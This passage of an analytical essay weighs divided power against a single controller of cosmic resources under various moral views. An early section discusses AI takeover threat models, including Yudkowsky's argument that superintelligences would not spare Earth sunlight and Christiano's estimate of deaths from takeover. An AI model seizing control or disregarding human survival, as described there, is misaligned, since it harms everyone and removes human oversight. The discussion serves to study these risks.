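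If AI systems ran the race, they might not wait for people's permission. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes how rapid industrial growth could kill people as a side effect, by boiling the oceans or taking the planet apart for materials. Ruth could live happily around another star, but only if somebody took her community there before Earth became uninhabitable.

Waste may also fall unevenly. Suppose competition wastes 1% of all resources. If every share shrinks by 1%, Ruth loses about 5 parts in 100 trillion. If one person in a hundred loses everything and the rest lose nothing, the wasted fraction, d, is still 1%, but Ruth has a 1% chance of losing everything. People without ships, armies or lawyers are the most likely to lose everything, so average waste is a poor guide to how safe a modest person would be.

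### What a single controller would spare

Waste makes little difference to Ruth, so her choice between divided power and a single controller depends largely on what the controller would leave her. A controller with even slight goodwill could give each of 10 billion people 99 star systems, enough to get them 99% of the way to everything they want, using only one two-billionth of all the stars. The human rulers she would have to fear are those who enjoy power over others, because they might see her comfort itself as a loss.

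An AI controller might feel no goodwill. The best-known argument that it would then spare nothing is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He imagines AI systems far more capable than people building a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. To leave a gap that let Earth keep its sunlight, they would have to give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had $170 billion, for $77. He argues that Arnault would say no, because giving away the money would do nothing for any goal of his.

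Yudkowsky also argues that trade wouldn't save Earth. Economists have shown that a country can gain from trading with another that is worse at producing everything, but that result assumes both countries go on existing. It doesn't show that a stronger party gains more by trading with a weaker one than by taking its land, and a superintelligence could probably do more with Earth's sunlight than people could.

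A controller with satiable values might stop before it reached Earth. Yudkowsky doesn't expect such a controller, because companies earn more from AI systems that push hard at difficult problems, and if one company settled for an easygoing AI, another would go further. He adds that an easygoing AI might find that building a tireless one was the easiest way to get what it wanted.

Yudkowsky later clarified that he was only answering people who believe AI would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He argues that size alone gives no protection, and that the AI would have to care about humans. If it did, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter, because keeping 8 billion human bodies running takes about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

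Much of the disagreement is about how likely an AI is to care even that much about people. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. That gain is so small that even a very weak preference about people would decide what happened to them. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50% rather than 99%.

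LessWrong readers of Yudkowsky's essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* debated its comparison with Arnault. One estimated that he had given about $100 million to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the poor would have been right. Another replied that he gives to causes he has chosen, and nothing singles out humanity among all the causes an AI might choose. A third proposed a different comparison. Arnault takes over your company, which was making $77 a year, and turns it into one that makes $170 billion, and you then ask him for a pension of $77 a year. Most people in his position would probably agree, because you are asking to keep what you already had.

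The pension comparison addresses the worry that humanity is just one more applicant, but it still relies on a human sense of fairness. Other commenters doubted that a little caring would be enough. An AI might value a person's survival at a dollar when keeping them alive costs more, because air, food and shelter are expensive on a planet that machines are dismantling. It might care about something close to human beings but not quite the same, and replace them with it. An AI that is slightly kind could also be slightly cruel.

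How much an AI would give up by sparing Earth is also less certain than the figure of 4.5 parts in 10 billion suggests. One commenter pointed out that an AI controlling the whole accessible universe would give up a far smaller fraction. Another replied that energy in the first years is worth more than its share of the total, because it powers early probes and every delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. But using the rest of the Solar System first and leaving Earth until last would avoid most of that delay.

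Ruth's choice depends on how the chance that divided power ends in ruin compares with the chance that a single controller leaves her nothing, including the chance that the struggle to become the controller kills her. She should prefer divided power whenever the first chance is smaller, almost whatever the level of waste. If divided power carried a 5% chance of ruin, she would have to be more than 95% sure of a controller's generosity before choosing one. Christiano's guess for an AI takeover is far below 95%. The two probabilities partly overlap, however, because the catastrophe in Gan's model includes people losing control of AI. A race among many developers could therefore produce the controller that Yudkowsky describes.

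## Total utilitarians and others who value every galaxy equally

Unlike Ruth, Daniel counts every galaxy that rivals burn as a loss. That seems to give him a good reason to prefer a single controller, who would have nobody to race. But the galaxies are valuable to Daniel only if the controller fills them with happy lives, and most people who might end up in control wouldn't want to do that.

### Why each galaxy counts the same

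The best-known view like Daniel's is total utilitarianism, the simplest additive view, on which the value of a population is the total welfare of everyone in it. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) defines an additive view as one that gives each individual's welfare a value and adds up the results. Every additive view is also separable, which means that anyone comparing two outcomes can ignore whatever they have in common. Daniel can therefore choose between two plans for one galaxy without knowing who lives in the next one, as long as his choice doesn't affect them.

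Views that aren't separable can have odd implications. Someone who wants to raise average welfare, for example, should have a happy child only if the child would be happier than the average person who has ever lived. To find out, the parent would have to study how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, and *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* argues that views are open to objections of this kind insofar as they aren't separable. The same problem arises with people in distant galaxies.

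Separability leads to linear values because one large region of space is much like another. If each galaxy adds its own value whatever happens in the others, and a civilisation could do about as much good in any of them, then each galaxy is worth one 20-billionth of the whole. Daniel would therefore give a tiny score to an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way. If competition wasted 25% of all galaxies and the best possible societies filled the rest, he would score the future at 0.75.

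The match is only approximate. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a larger civilisation might do more with each galaxy because its members could specialise and trade, and they assume that these gains level off at large scales. If they didn't, Daniel would be more willing to gamble. For example, if doubling his resources multiplied their value by 2.14 instead of 2, he would need a guaranteed 1.5% of everything, instead of 1%, to give up a 1% chance of the whole.

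People don't have to be utilitarians to value every galaxy equally. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, could support 10^23 people if 10 billion lived around an average star. Each second of delay in settling it therefore loses more than 10 trillion potential lives, or about 10^29 if computers ran simulated people instead.

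Bostrom argued that this loss should trouble anyone who doesn't count one person's welfare for less because many other happy people exist, and who doesn't care less about the future because it is far away. They might value friendship, character and beauty as well as happiness, and even diversity, which a growing population adds to more and more slowly, as long as some significant part of what they value keeps adding up.

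Bostrom also concluded that delay matters far less than survival. Galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Waste is much worse than a short delay because a burned galaxy is gone for good. Daniel would give up about 1% of all galaxies to cut extinction risk by one percentage point, so burning that many would be about as bad for him as a delay of over 10 million years.

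### Sharing or drawing lots

Daniel is indifferent between a sure 1% of a divided world and a 1% chance of controlling everything if sharing wastes nothing, and he prefers the 1% chance if sharing wastes anything. But he doesn't mind who creates the happy lives, so his own chance of control matters less than the combined chance of everyone who shares his values. If they are 1% of all powerholders, they will together own 1% of a divided world, and there is a 1% chance that a controller chosen at random will be one of them. The comparison is therefore the same even if Daniel himself has no power.

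Nobody would choose a real controller at random, though. Let s be the share of resources that people with Daniel's values would have in a divided world, and c the chance that a single controller would have those values. Divided power is better for Daniel when s(1 − d) > c, so his break-even waste is

d* = 1 − c/s

This formula and the other calculations with waste in this section are original to this report. If the likely controller is a tenth as likely as a typical powerholder to share Daniel's values, he should accept up to 90% waste to avoid a single controller. If the controller is more likely than a typical powerholder to share them, he should prefer a single controller, as he did with better odds of winning when only his own chances counted.

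There are reasons to expect a low c. Forethought notes that many ways to concentrate power have bad selection effects. Someone prepared to overthrow a government and rule alone is probably less interested than most people in the happiness of strangers in distant galaxies. A dictator may also have less chance to improve. Forethought imagines one surrounded by yes-men who depend on him and don't dare challenge his values. It expects most of the benefit of arguing with equals to come from going from one powerholder to between 10 and 100. If such arguments raised the proportion of people who came round to Daniel's view from 1% to 1.5%, Daniel should accept waste of up to a third to get that increase.

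Some people think that almost any controller, even a dictator, would work out what makes the future valuable and then bring it about, given good AI advisers and time to reflect. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, reports that a surprising number of people who read its drafts held this view.

MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree that everyone's values would converge. If there are objective truths about ethics, they would probably seem strange to most people, and many who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to converge. Even two utilitarians could disagree about what happiness is, or about which kinds of brain or computer produce the most of it. If everybody did converge, Daniel could trust almost any controller. But he could also trust a divided world,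 because people who wanted the same things for the universe would have little reason to waste its resources fighting each other.

Daniel might decide to raise c by seeking power himself. The essay considers someone who has a billionth of the world's power in a future where nobody else comes to share their values. Multiplying that power a hundredfold over a lifetime would raise the value of the future from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what it would be if they controlled everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the same person could do more good if many people would come to share their values. The future would then be worth much more to begin with, and lowering the chance of catastrophe by one part in 100,000 would achieve about as much as the hundredfold gain in power.

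### When few people want the distant galaxies

So far, everybody has used their own share of the universe. But if most people are like Ruth, they have almost no use for distant galaxies, and someone like Daniel could buy them cheaply.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes a simple model of this, which it credits to MacAskill. The model includes bodhisattvas, who want what Daniel wants, easygoers, who are like Ruth, and "rivals". Rivals also have linear values, but their goals are incompatible with those of the bodhisattvas. They might want space left untouched, or full of copies of themselves, or full of beings that flourish in some way the bodhisattvas think worthless.

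In the model, the powerholders hold an auction for space after AI has transformed the world. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, and the bodhisattvas and rivals split everything farther out. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal resources, the bodhisattvas get B/(B + R) of the distant galaxies, which hold almost all of the attainable value. The LessWrong essay *Stratified Utopia* is named after this kind of outcome, in which ordinary values get the resources near Earth and exotic ones get distant galaxies and the far future.

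Let p be the fraction of people who are bodhisattvas and q the fraction who are rivals. With a great many powerholders, the bodhisattvas' expected share is p/(p + q). With only a few, there may be nobody among them who wants the distant galaxies, and then the galaxies stay empty. For N powerholders drawn at random, the expected share is

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

where the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them is a bodhisattva or a rival. Forethought's example has one bodhisattva and one rival in every 10,000 people. The table uses the same rates, and its last column gives the waste that would make Daniel indifferent between N powerholders and one chosen at random.

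| Powerholders (N) | Bodhisattvas' expected share, no waste | Break-even waste d* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | – |
| 2 | 0.02% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 99.98% |
| 1 million | 50% | 99.98% |

Two powerholders are twice as likely as one to include a bodhisattva, so Daniel would rather have two even if they wasted nearly half of all resources. With a hundred, even 90% waste, the highest of the three levels set out earlier, would leave him about ten times better off than with one.

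The gains stop once there are enough powerholders that somebody almost certainly wants the distant galaxies. After that, extra powerholders add bodhisattvas and rivals in equal numbers, so the expected share stays at 50%. Extra powerholders can also include people who would destroy what everyone else values, and when Forethought accounts for them, the best number of powerholders falls to around 10,000.

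### The break-even formula

With many powerholders, waste cuts the bodhisattvas' expected share to (1 − d) × p/(p + q). A single controller chosen at random is a bodhisattva with probability p. So divided power is better for Daniel when

(1 − d) × p/(p + q) > p

Dividing both sides by p and multiplying by (p + q) gives 1 − d > p + q, so the break-even waste is

d* = 1 − (p + q)

A random controller would want the distant galaxies with probability p + q. Otherwise the controller is an easygoer, who leaves them empty, and to Daniel an empty galaxy is as bad as a burned one. Under a random controller, Daniel therefore loses an average fraction 1 − (p + q) of the universe to neglect. Dividing power is better for him unless competition burns a larger fraction.

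| People with linear values (p + q) | Break-even waste d* |
|---|---|
| 2 in 10,000 | 99.98% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% |
| Everyone | 0% |

If competition wastes 90%, Daniel should prefer a random controller once more than a tenth of people have linear values. If it wastes 25%, more than three-quarters of people would need to have linear values, and if it wastes 1%, almost everybody would.

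The number of linear holders on Daniel's side doesn't affect d*. Suppose he finds out that half of the people he took for fellow bodhisattvas disagree with him about which minds are happiest, and would fill their galaxies with what he considers the wrong ones. His side's share of a divided universe falls by half, but so does the chance that a random controller is on his side. The value of d* also stays the same if he thinks the rivals' galaxies are worth something, say a tenth as much as his own, because this raises the value of a divided universe and the expected value of a random controller in the same proportion.

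The amount he stands to gain does change. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that on linear views, the best uses of resources probably achieve far more per galaxy than almost any others, so even a universe full of free and happy people could fall far short of the best outcome. On that view, Daniel's true allies may be very rare. If rivals are a hundred times as common as bodhisattvas, his side can expect only about 1% of the universe, however well people share it.

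### If the easygoing controller isn't so easygoing

In the model, an easygoing controller is worth nothing to Daniel beyond a galaxy or a few. But most people care a little about strangers. If someone controlled 20 billion galaxies and needed only one to satisfy all their other wants, even a weak preference for happy lives might decide how they used the rest.

Suppose an easygoing controller would put 1% of the distant galaxies to the use that Daniel favours. With one bodhisattva and one rival in every 10,000 people, his break-even waste falls only from 99.98% to about 98%. It would fall to 80% if the controller gave 10%, and to zero at 50%, because Daniel would then do as well under the controller as in a divided world without waste. The ratio of bodhisattvas to rivals now matters too. If rivals were a hundred times as common as bodhisattvas, a controller who gave 1% would be as good for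 Daniel as a divided world without waste.

Today's rich people offer some evidence about how generous such a controller would be. *Convergence and Compromise* puts the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion. A 5% return on that would be $800 billion a year, and billionaires give away about $50 billion, around 6% of that income. They give it to universities, hospitals, museums and many other causes, so a total utilitarian would count only part of it as well spent. But a controller who gave Daniel's cause even a tenth of that 6% would be worth about 60 times as much to him as the one-in-10,000 chance of a fellow bodhisattva.

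### If the others don't sell

In a divided world, Daniel depends on easygoers selling their distant galaxies to people who want them, which they would have good reason to do, since the galaxies are worth almost nothing to them. But the powerholders may not hold an auction. Forethought warns that if they decided by majority vote, the majority could ban things it didn't care for but a minority valued highly. A world of easygoers might vote to leave distant space alone, perhaps because settling it seemed dangerous, and Daniel would be outvoted by about 10,000 to one.

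At the lowest rates, this danger alone wouldn't make him prefer a random controller. If there were a 50% chance of a ban, and competition wasted 90% otherwise, his side could still expect 2.5% of the universe, which is 250 times the one-in-10,000 chance that a random controller would be a bodhisattva.

Richer rivals wouldn't change Daniel's break-even waste much either. The model gives bodhisattvas and rivals the same resources on average. If each rival had ten times as much as each bodhisattva, Daniel's side would get about 9% of the distant galaxies instead of 50%, but the break-even waste would still be about 99.9%. It's hard to tell which group would be richer. Altruists may save more because they care about people who will live long after them, and so own a growing share of the world's wealth. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a patient person may just as well be serving a misguided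 ideology.

Threats could do Daniel more harm. A rival might threaten to fill galaxies with suffering unless the bodhisattvas handed over most of theirs, a threat worth making only against people who care about suffering. If the rival carried it out, the result would be worse for Daniel than a burned galaxy. Suppose people used 1% of the universe to carry out threats, and a galaxy of suffering is as bad as a galaxy of happiness is good. Daniel's side would lose a fiftieth of the value of its share if it held half of the universe, and all of that value if it held only 1%.

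The model also assumes that powerholders are as unlike each other as any two humans. Forethought says this is most doubtful when there are few of them, because a small group that seizes power, such as the employees of one AI company, will often be close-knit. A hundred people who had come to think alike would be worth about as much to Daniel as one person. He would get the 0.01% in the first row of the table instead of the 1% in the fourth, and he would lose some of that if they later fell out with each other.

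### More people who want galaxies, more waste

The formula treats d and p + q as separate numbers, but they rise together, because linear holders are the ones who race. Dai's toy contest shows where the two become equal. In it, ten holders each own a tenth of one galaxy and may compete for a second galaxy. Suppose that each linear holder wants something different and that the satisfied holders give up what they don't need.

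| Linear holders, out of ten | Waste from racing | Waste Daniel should accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 80% |
| 5 | 25% | 50% |
| 6 | 30% | 40% |
| 7 | 35% | 30% |
| 10 | 45% | 0% |

Daniel should prefer the race to a controller picked at random from the ten if he is one of six or fewer racers, and the random controller if he is one of seven or more.

The number of racing factions matters more than the number of linear holders, since people who share Daniel's values have no reason to race him. If all linear holders belonged to two camps, they would waste no more than two rivals would. But rivals might disagree with each other as much as they do with Daniel. Under the rule of Dai's contest, k equal factions that have enough resources use up (k − 1)/k of whatever they compete for. If two in every 10,000 people are linear holders, Daniel's break-even waste is 99.98%, and more than 5,000 factions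 would exceed it. A population of 10 billion would include 2 million linear holders, so 5,000 factions isn't absurd.

But factions that start out sharing one solar system would need many rounds to approach that level of waste. If the race is short, as Sandberg's calculations suggest, even a very large number of factions would waste little.

### How common linear values might be

Almost everything now depends on p + q, and the published estimates disagree by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

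Forethought estimates how common bodhisattvas are by multiplying three guesses. Between 0.1% and 50% of people would be committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing the most good. Of those, 10% to 50% would reflect in the right way, and of those, between 1% and 100% would have started from the right intuitions. The product ranges from one person in a million to one in four. Forethought thinks rivals may be about as common, because much of what makes someone a bodhisattva, such as caring what happens in distant galaxies, also makes someone a rival.

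At the low end of that range, no plausible amount of racing would make Daniel prefer a random controller. At the high end, a quarter of people would be bodhisattvas and another quarter rivals, so his break-even waste would be 50%. He would accept waste at the middle estimate of 25%, but not at the highest estimate.

*Convergence and Compromise* considers how many people with linear values would be altruists. Very few people now hold values on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruistic. But great wealth and more reflection could give many other people linear wants, some of which will be selfish.

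MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people whose preferences are roughly linear. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, for example, about one linear holder in 100 would be. This implies that about a tenth of all people have linear preferences, whatever N is, so Daniel's break-even waste would be 90%, the highest of the three levels. By this guess, he should prefer divided power in almost any race that the sources describe, although his side would end up with only a hundredth of what was left.

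Survey answers about money suggest a somewhat higher figure. If the roughly one quarter of respondents who chose the top sum in Bain and Bongiorno's survey really valued resources linearly, Daniel's break-even waste would be about 75%. But someone who would like $100 billion may still not value a second galaxy.

The highest estimate comes from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, which calls it "reasonably likely" that people will have linear preferences. It argues that after advanced AI, people will be so rich that they quickly satisfy every want that levels off. Anyone with a linear want, however faint, will then spend nearly everything on it. If that is true of everybody, p + q is 1 and Daniel should prefer a random controller to any division that wastes anything, unless people agree to jointly fund something they all value a little.

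According to the same essay, easygoers may not keep their resources for long even if they are in the majority. They would probably refuse risky deals that are favorable on average, such as swapping resources near Earth for a larger amount farther away that aliens might already occupy. Linear holders would accept those deals and end up with most of the resources.

This is roughly what happens in the auction, and it is good for Daniel, but it also changes who would be likely to take sole control. The formula d* = 1 − (p + q) assumes that every person is equally likely to do so. After the trading, a struggle for control would probably favour those who own the most, and nearly all of them would be linear holders. The chance that a bodhisattva won would then be about p/(p + q), the same as the bodhisattvas' share of the divided universe, and the break-even waste would be close to zero. With one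 bodhisattva and one rival in every 10,000 people, Daniel should fear a random controller before the auction, because the chance that they share his values is one in 10,000, but after the auction that chance is one in two.

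## Moral views with an upper limit, and people unsure which view is right

Daniel's linear values commit him to gambles that few people would take. *No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion happy, free people live at peace on a restored Earth and elsewhere in the Solar System. This society reaches only one of the accessible universe's roughly 10^22 stars, so it achieves about one part in 10^22 of what Daniel wants. He would give it up for a 0.001% chance of the best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction.

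Milder gambles also trouble MacAskill. In the *Existential Choices Symposium*, a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025, he considered a gamble with a 10% chance of a common-sense utopia 20 times as large and a 90% chance of extinction. Daniel should take it, because it doubles the expected value. MacAskill thought taking it looked wrong, though he also found the alternatives to linear values very problematic.

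One alternative is to cap value, so that no outcome can be better than some fixed amount, however many resources anyone uses. MacAskill also mentioned a technical argument for this, which is that the usual axioms of rational choice, extended in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, allow only capped values.

Suppose Naomi, like Daniel, cares about happy lives wherever they are, but thinks their total value levels off. How much she loses from competitive waste depends on what the upper limit applies to.

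### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

The most natural upper limit, according to Forethought, is on the total value of everything that exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that in practice this kind of limit makes Naomi almost exactly like Daniel. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can reach, so other civilisations probably exist, and humanity could change the total only slightly. A small enough piece of a smooth curve is nearly a straight line, so Naomi's values are nearly linear over the range humanity can affect, and waste is about as bad by her values as by Daniel's.

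We can test this with two curves, using original arithmetic. Let W be the amount of good elsewhere in the universe and D the amount that humanity would add if it wasted nothing. Suppose first that Naomi values a universe with X units of good at X/(X + B), a curve like Ruth's that reaches half of its ceiling when X equals B. Humanity then adds

(W + D)/(W + D + B) − W/(W + B) = BD/((W + B)(W + D + B))

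If W is far larger than D, the argument works, because halving D barely changes the denominator of this fraction and so roughly halves what humanity adds.

Now suppose that she values the same universe at 1 − e^(−X/B), another curve that climbs and levels off at 1. Humanity adds

e^(−W/B) × (1 − e^(−D/B))

W appears only in the first factor, which shrinks every option by the same proportion. The second factor levels off once D is several times B, however large W is. On this curve, Naomi can lose many galaxies and hardly mind, even in a universe full of other civilisations.

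The table compares the two curves when B is a tenth of D. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* notes that the accessible universe is at most 1/154 of the whole, so W is either zero or 153 times D. The larger value assumes that other civilisations do as well with their galaxies as humanity could with its own.

| Waste | Loss on X/(X + B), nobody else exists | Loss on X/(X + B), W = 153D | Loss on 1 − e^(−X/B), either case |
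|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09% | 1.0% | 0.0005% |
| 25% | 2.9% | 24.9% | 0.05% |
| 90% | 45% | 89.9% | 37% |

Each loss is a percentage of what humanity would have added without waste. The same differences appear in the choice between a guaranteed 1% share of a divided universe and a 1% chance of controlling all of it. Naomi's break-even waste is about 91% in the first column of losses, 0.6% in the second and 90% in the third.

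So even when humanity's part is small compared with the whole, the curve still has to be almost as steep after humanity's contribution as before it. With W at 153 times D, the first curve gets only about 1% less steep over that stretch, but the second gets about 22,000 times less steep. If B were much larger than D, both curves would be nearly straight there, and waste would be a full loss to Naomi on either.

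Neither curve is obviously right. The second has the advantage that Naomi, like Daniel, can compare gambles on Earth without knowing anything about distant aliens, whereas the first requires her to guess how many there are.

That guess matters because, on the first curve, humanity adds about 0.9 if the universe is otherwise empty, but only about 4 millionths if W is 153 times D. The empty universe contributes more to the value Naomi expects humanity to add unless she gives it less than about a 1 in 200,000 chance. If she thinks the two possibilities equally likely, wasting 25% loses 2.9% of the value she could have expected humanity to add, the same as if she knew that we were alone. So a view with a ceiling on the universe's value behaves linearly only for someone who is almost certain that other civilisations are common and whose curve has the right shape. If the universe contains infinitely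 many happy civilisations, it has already reached the ceiling, and nothing people do makes any difference on Naomi's view.

### Average utilitarianism

Average utilitarians think a population is better when its average welfare is higher. They seem even easier to satisfy than Naomi, since a small population can have a high average.

For an average utilitarian, future lives have to outweigh past ones. Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas estimate in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that at least 5 × 10^20 vertebrates have lived on Earth in the last 500 million years, mostly small animals whose lifetime welfare was probably close to zero. Adding 10^22 people with perfect lives would bring the average to about 95% of perfection. At 10 billion people per star, that would take about ten galaxies. If Earth were the only place with life, an average utilitarian could lose nearly all of the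 other 20 billion reachable galaxies with little regret.

The picture changes if there are many more lives elsewhere. Suppose that Z individuals with an average welfare of c will exist whatever we do. Adding n people with a welfare of w changes the overall average by

n(w − c)/(Z + n)

When Z is much larger than n, this is close to n(w − c)/Z, so adding twice as many people has about twice the effect. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as the unaffected population grows, average utilitarianism comes to rank options the same way as a view that adds up how far each person's welfare is above c. That view is linear in the number of people.

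In one of their examples, 10 billion people have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else exists, an average utilitarian prefers the first option however many new people the second would create. If there is a huge population elsewhere with an average welfare of zero, they prefer the second option if it creates more than about 6.7 billion people.

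They also calculate how much the present generation should sacrifice to reduce the risk of extinction. They assume 10 billion people now and 10^17 in the future, roughly the number who could live on Earth if its population stayed at today's size for a billion years. They also assume that future people are twice as well off as people today and that the background population has an average welfare of zero. For an average utilitarian, cutting the risk by one in a billion is worth sacrificing about 0.0000002% of the present generation's welfare if there is no background population, 0.0004% if the background contains 10^13 individuals, and 2% if it contains 10^20. A view that simply adds up welfare would also recommend 2%.

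In the middle case, the size of the background is what counts, and a future with half as many people would be worth nearly as much. Waste matters in full only in the last case, where the background is far larger than the future population. A civilisation spread over many galaxies could include up to 10^52 lives, so Earth's past animals would be far too few to make up such a background. A background that large would require many alien civilisations as large as ours, and Tarsney and Thomas call their existence entirely speculative.

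As with Naomi, the possibility that we are alone then dominates the calculation. Suppose an average utilitarian thinks it equally likely that humanity is alone and that there are 1,000 other civilisations of the same size. Burning half of our galaxies would reduce what humanity could be expected to add to the average by at most about 0.05%.

If alien lives are better than ours, every galaxy that humanity fills lowers average welfare, so an average utilitarian should be glad when rivals waste a galaxy that humanity would otherwise have filled.

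The same theorem covers "variable value" views, which Thomas Hurka introduced as a compromise between total and average utilitarianism. These views multiply average welfare by a number that rises with population size but levels off. Once that number is nearly constant, our actions matter only through their effect on the average, which is linear when the background population is large enough. How large it must be depends on the curve, because the number can level off at any population size.

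An average utilitarian could also have linear values without any aliens. In the *Existential Choices Symposium*, MacAskill imagined creating one being, "Mr Utility Monster", whose wellbeing rises in proportion to its resources. An average utilitarian could give it everything. Average wellbeing would then be the monster's wellbeing divided by the number of individuals who have ever lived, so burning half of all galaxies would halve the average. This works only if such a being is possible. If every mind has a maximum wellbeing, the ten-galaxy calculation applies instead.

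### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

Naomi could avoid guessing about aliens by putting the ceiling only on what humanity adds to the universe. Waste would then be unimportant to her only if the ceiling were low. If the accessible universe held ten times the resources needed to get halfway to the ceiling, losing 90% of them would mean losing 45% of the value, as in the first column of losses in the table. If it held only a thousandth of the resources needed, her view would be nearly indistinguishable from Daniel's.

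MacAskill expects any such ceiling to be very low by cosmic standards, because the main reason to believe in one is the intuition that a common-sense utopia would already be a great success. In the symposium, he guessed that such a utopia, confined to the Solar System, would be more than halfway to the ceiling. If one star system is enough to get Naomi halfway to her ceiling, wasting 90% of the accessible universe reduces the value she assigns to the future by about one part in 10^21.

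Her position is then like Ruth's in most respects, and the risk of extinction matters far more to her than waste. But unlike Ruth, who wants a particular community to do well, Naomi doesn't mind who the happy people are or where they live. That gives her an extra reason to favour divided power. Suppose each powerholder has a 10% chance of building a society that she would consider good. The chance that at least one does so is 10% with a single controller and 99.997% with 100 powerholders who choose independently. Even if competition wasted 90% of every share, each of the 100 would have millions of galaxies left to build it in. She would also have to worry about the bad societies if her view lets their suffering cancel out the good.

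An awkward consequence of a ceiling on humanity's contribution is that Naomi can prefer one option even when another gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. Forethought describes this as violating stochastic dominance. Suppose there is an even chance that distant aliens are flourishing, which adds 10 to the value of the universe, and otherwise there are no aliens.

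| | Humanity adds, if no aliens | Humanity adds, if aliens flourish | Value of the universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 5 | 5 | 5 or 15 |
| Option B | 16 | 0 | 16 or 10 |

Option B is better for the universe, because its worse result beats A's worse one and its better result beats A's better one. But if humanity's contribution has a ceiling and 5 is nearly enough to reach it, Naomi should choose A. She would be refusing to make the universe better because she wanted humanity to be the one to improve it.

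Tarsney and Thomas find a related problem for average utilitarians who try to escape the theorem by counting only the people their choices can still affect. Suppose Ann must create either a person with welfare 0 who lives now or a person with welfare −1 who lives later. Ben will then create either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6, and he will ignore anyone who has already died.

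If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben will create the one person at 6, and the average will be 3 by Ann's count. If she creates the miserable person, Ben will create the three people at 5 to make up for that life, and the average will be 3.5, so she creates the miserable person. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which averages 3.75 by Ann's count and 5 by Ben's.

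### When someone isn't sure which view is right

These problems might leave Naomi undecided between Daniel's linear values and a view that puts a low limit on how much value humanity can add. Suppose she can help set up a world authority that would stop any race for space. If she doesn't, competition will waste 25% of all resources. If she does, nothing will be wasted and people will use the resources just as well, but the struggle to set it up will have a 5% chance of killing everyone.

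| | Value on linear values | Value with a low ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Divided power, 25% waste | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| World authority, 5% chance of extinction | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The losses in the two columns can't be compared until the columns share a unit. The loss from the wrong choice seems four times as large on linear values (0.20) as with a low ceiling (0.05), but the numbers in each column only describe which gambles someone with that view would accept. If we multiplied every number in the first column by 1,000, Daniel would make the same choices, but the linear loss would look 4,000 times as large as the low-ceiling loss.

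The table puts both views on the earlier scale from extinction (0) to the best feasible future (1). This requires assuming that the difference between those two outcomes matters equally on either view. Naomi might weight each column by her confidence in that view and choose the option with the higher average. By that method, she should support the authority if she is more than 20% confident in linear values.

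Other scales give other answers. If everything at stake on linear values matters k times as much as the table assumes, she should support the authority when her confidence in them is above

1/(1 + 4k)

One way to choose k is to make the values of possible futures vary by the same amount on both views, so that neither view has higher stakes in general. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. Humanity goes extinct in 50 of them, reaches a common-sense utopia in 49 and fills the universe with happy lives in one. With a ceiling low enough to make the utopia almost ideal, half of the futures are worth 0 and half are worth nearly 1. On linear values, 99 of them are worth almost nothing. The standard deviation is about five times as large with the ceiling, so k has to be about 5 to make the two equal. Naomi should then support the authority if she is more than about 5% confident in linear values.

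Naomi might instead assume that the two views agree about small things, such as the value of the first village of happy people, and differ only at larger scales, where the ceiling starts to matter. On that assumption, k is about 10^22, because the accessible universe has about that many stars. She should therefore do what Daniel would do unless she is practically certain that he is wrong.

Forethought rejects the method that gives each view's best outcome the same value, using an example from astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, someone undecided between the two views would have had to cut the weight of linear values to less than a billionth of what it had been when judging any project of a fixed size, such as saving one star system. It seems absurd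 that discovering more galaxies should make a view that values galaxies so much less important.

The objection has less force for waste, because d is a fraction. A race that burns a quarter of the universe causes a loss of 0.25 on linear values whether the universe has one galaxy or 20 billion. But if the method is wrong in general, Naomi has no good reason to rely on it here, and the methods that Forethought considers most plausible give more weight to linear values. Forethought also warns that these comparisons are very difficult. In its example, a cautious option is much better than an ambitious one by the first method, slightly better by the second and much worse by a third, which compares views by finding outcomes on which they agree.

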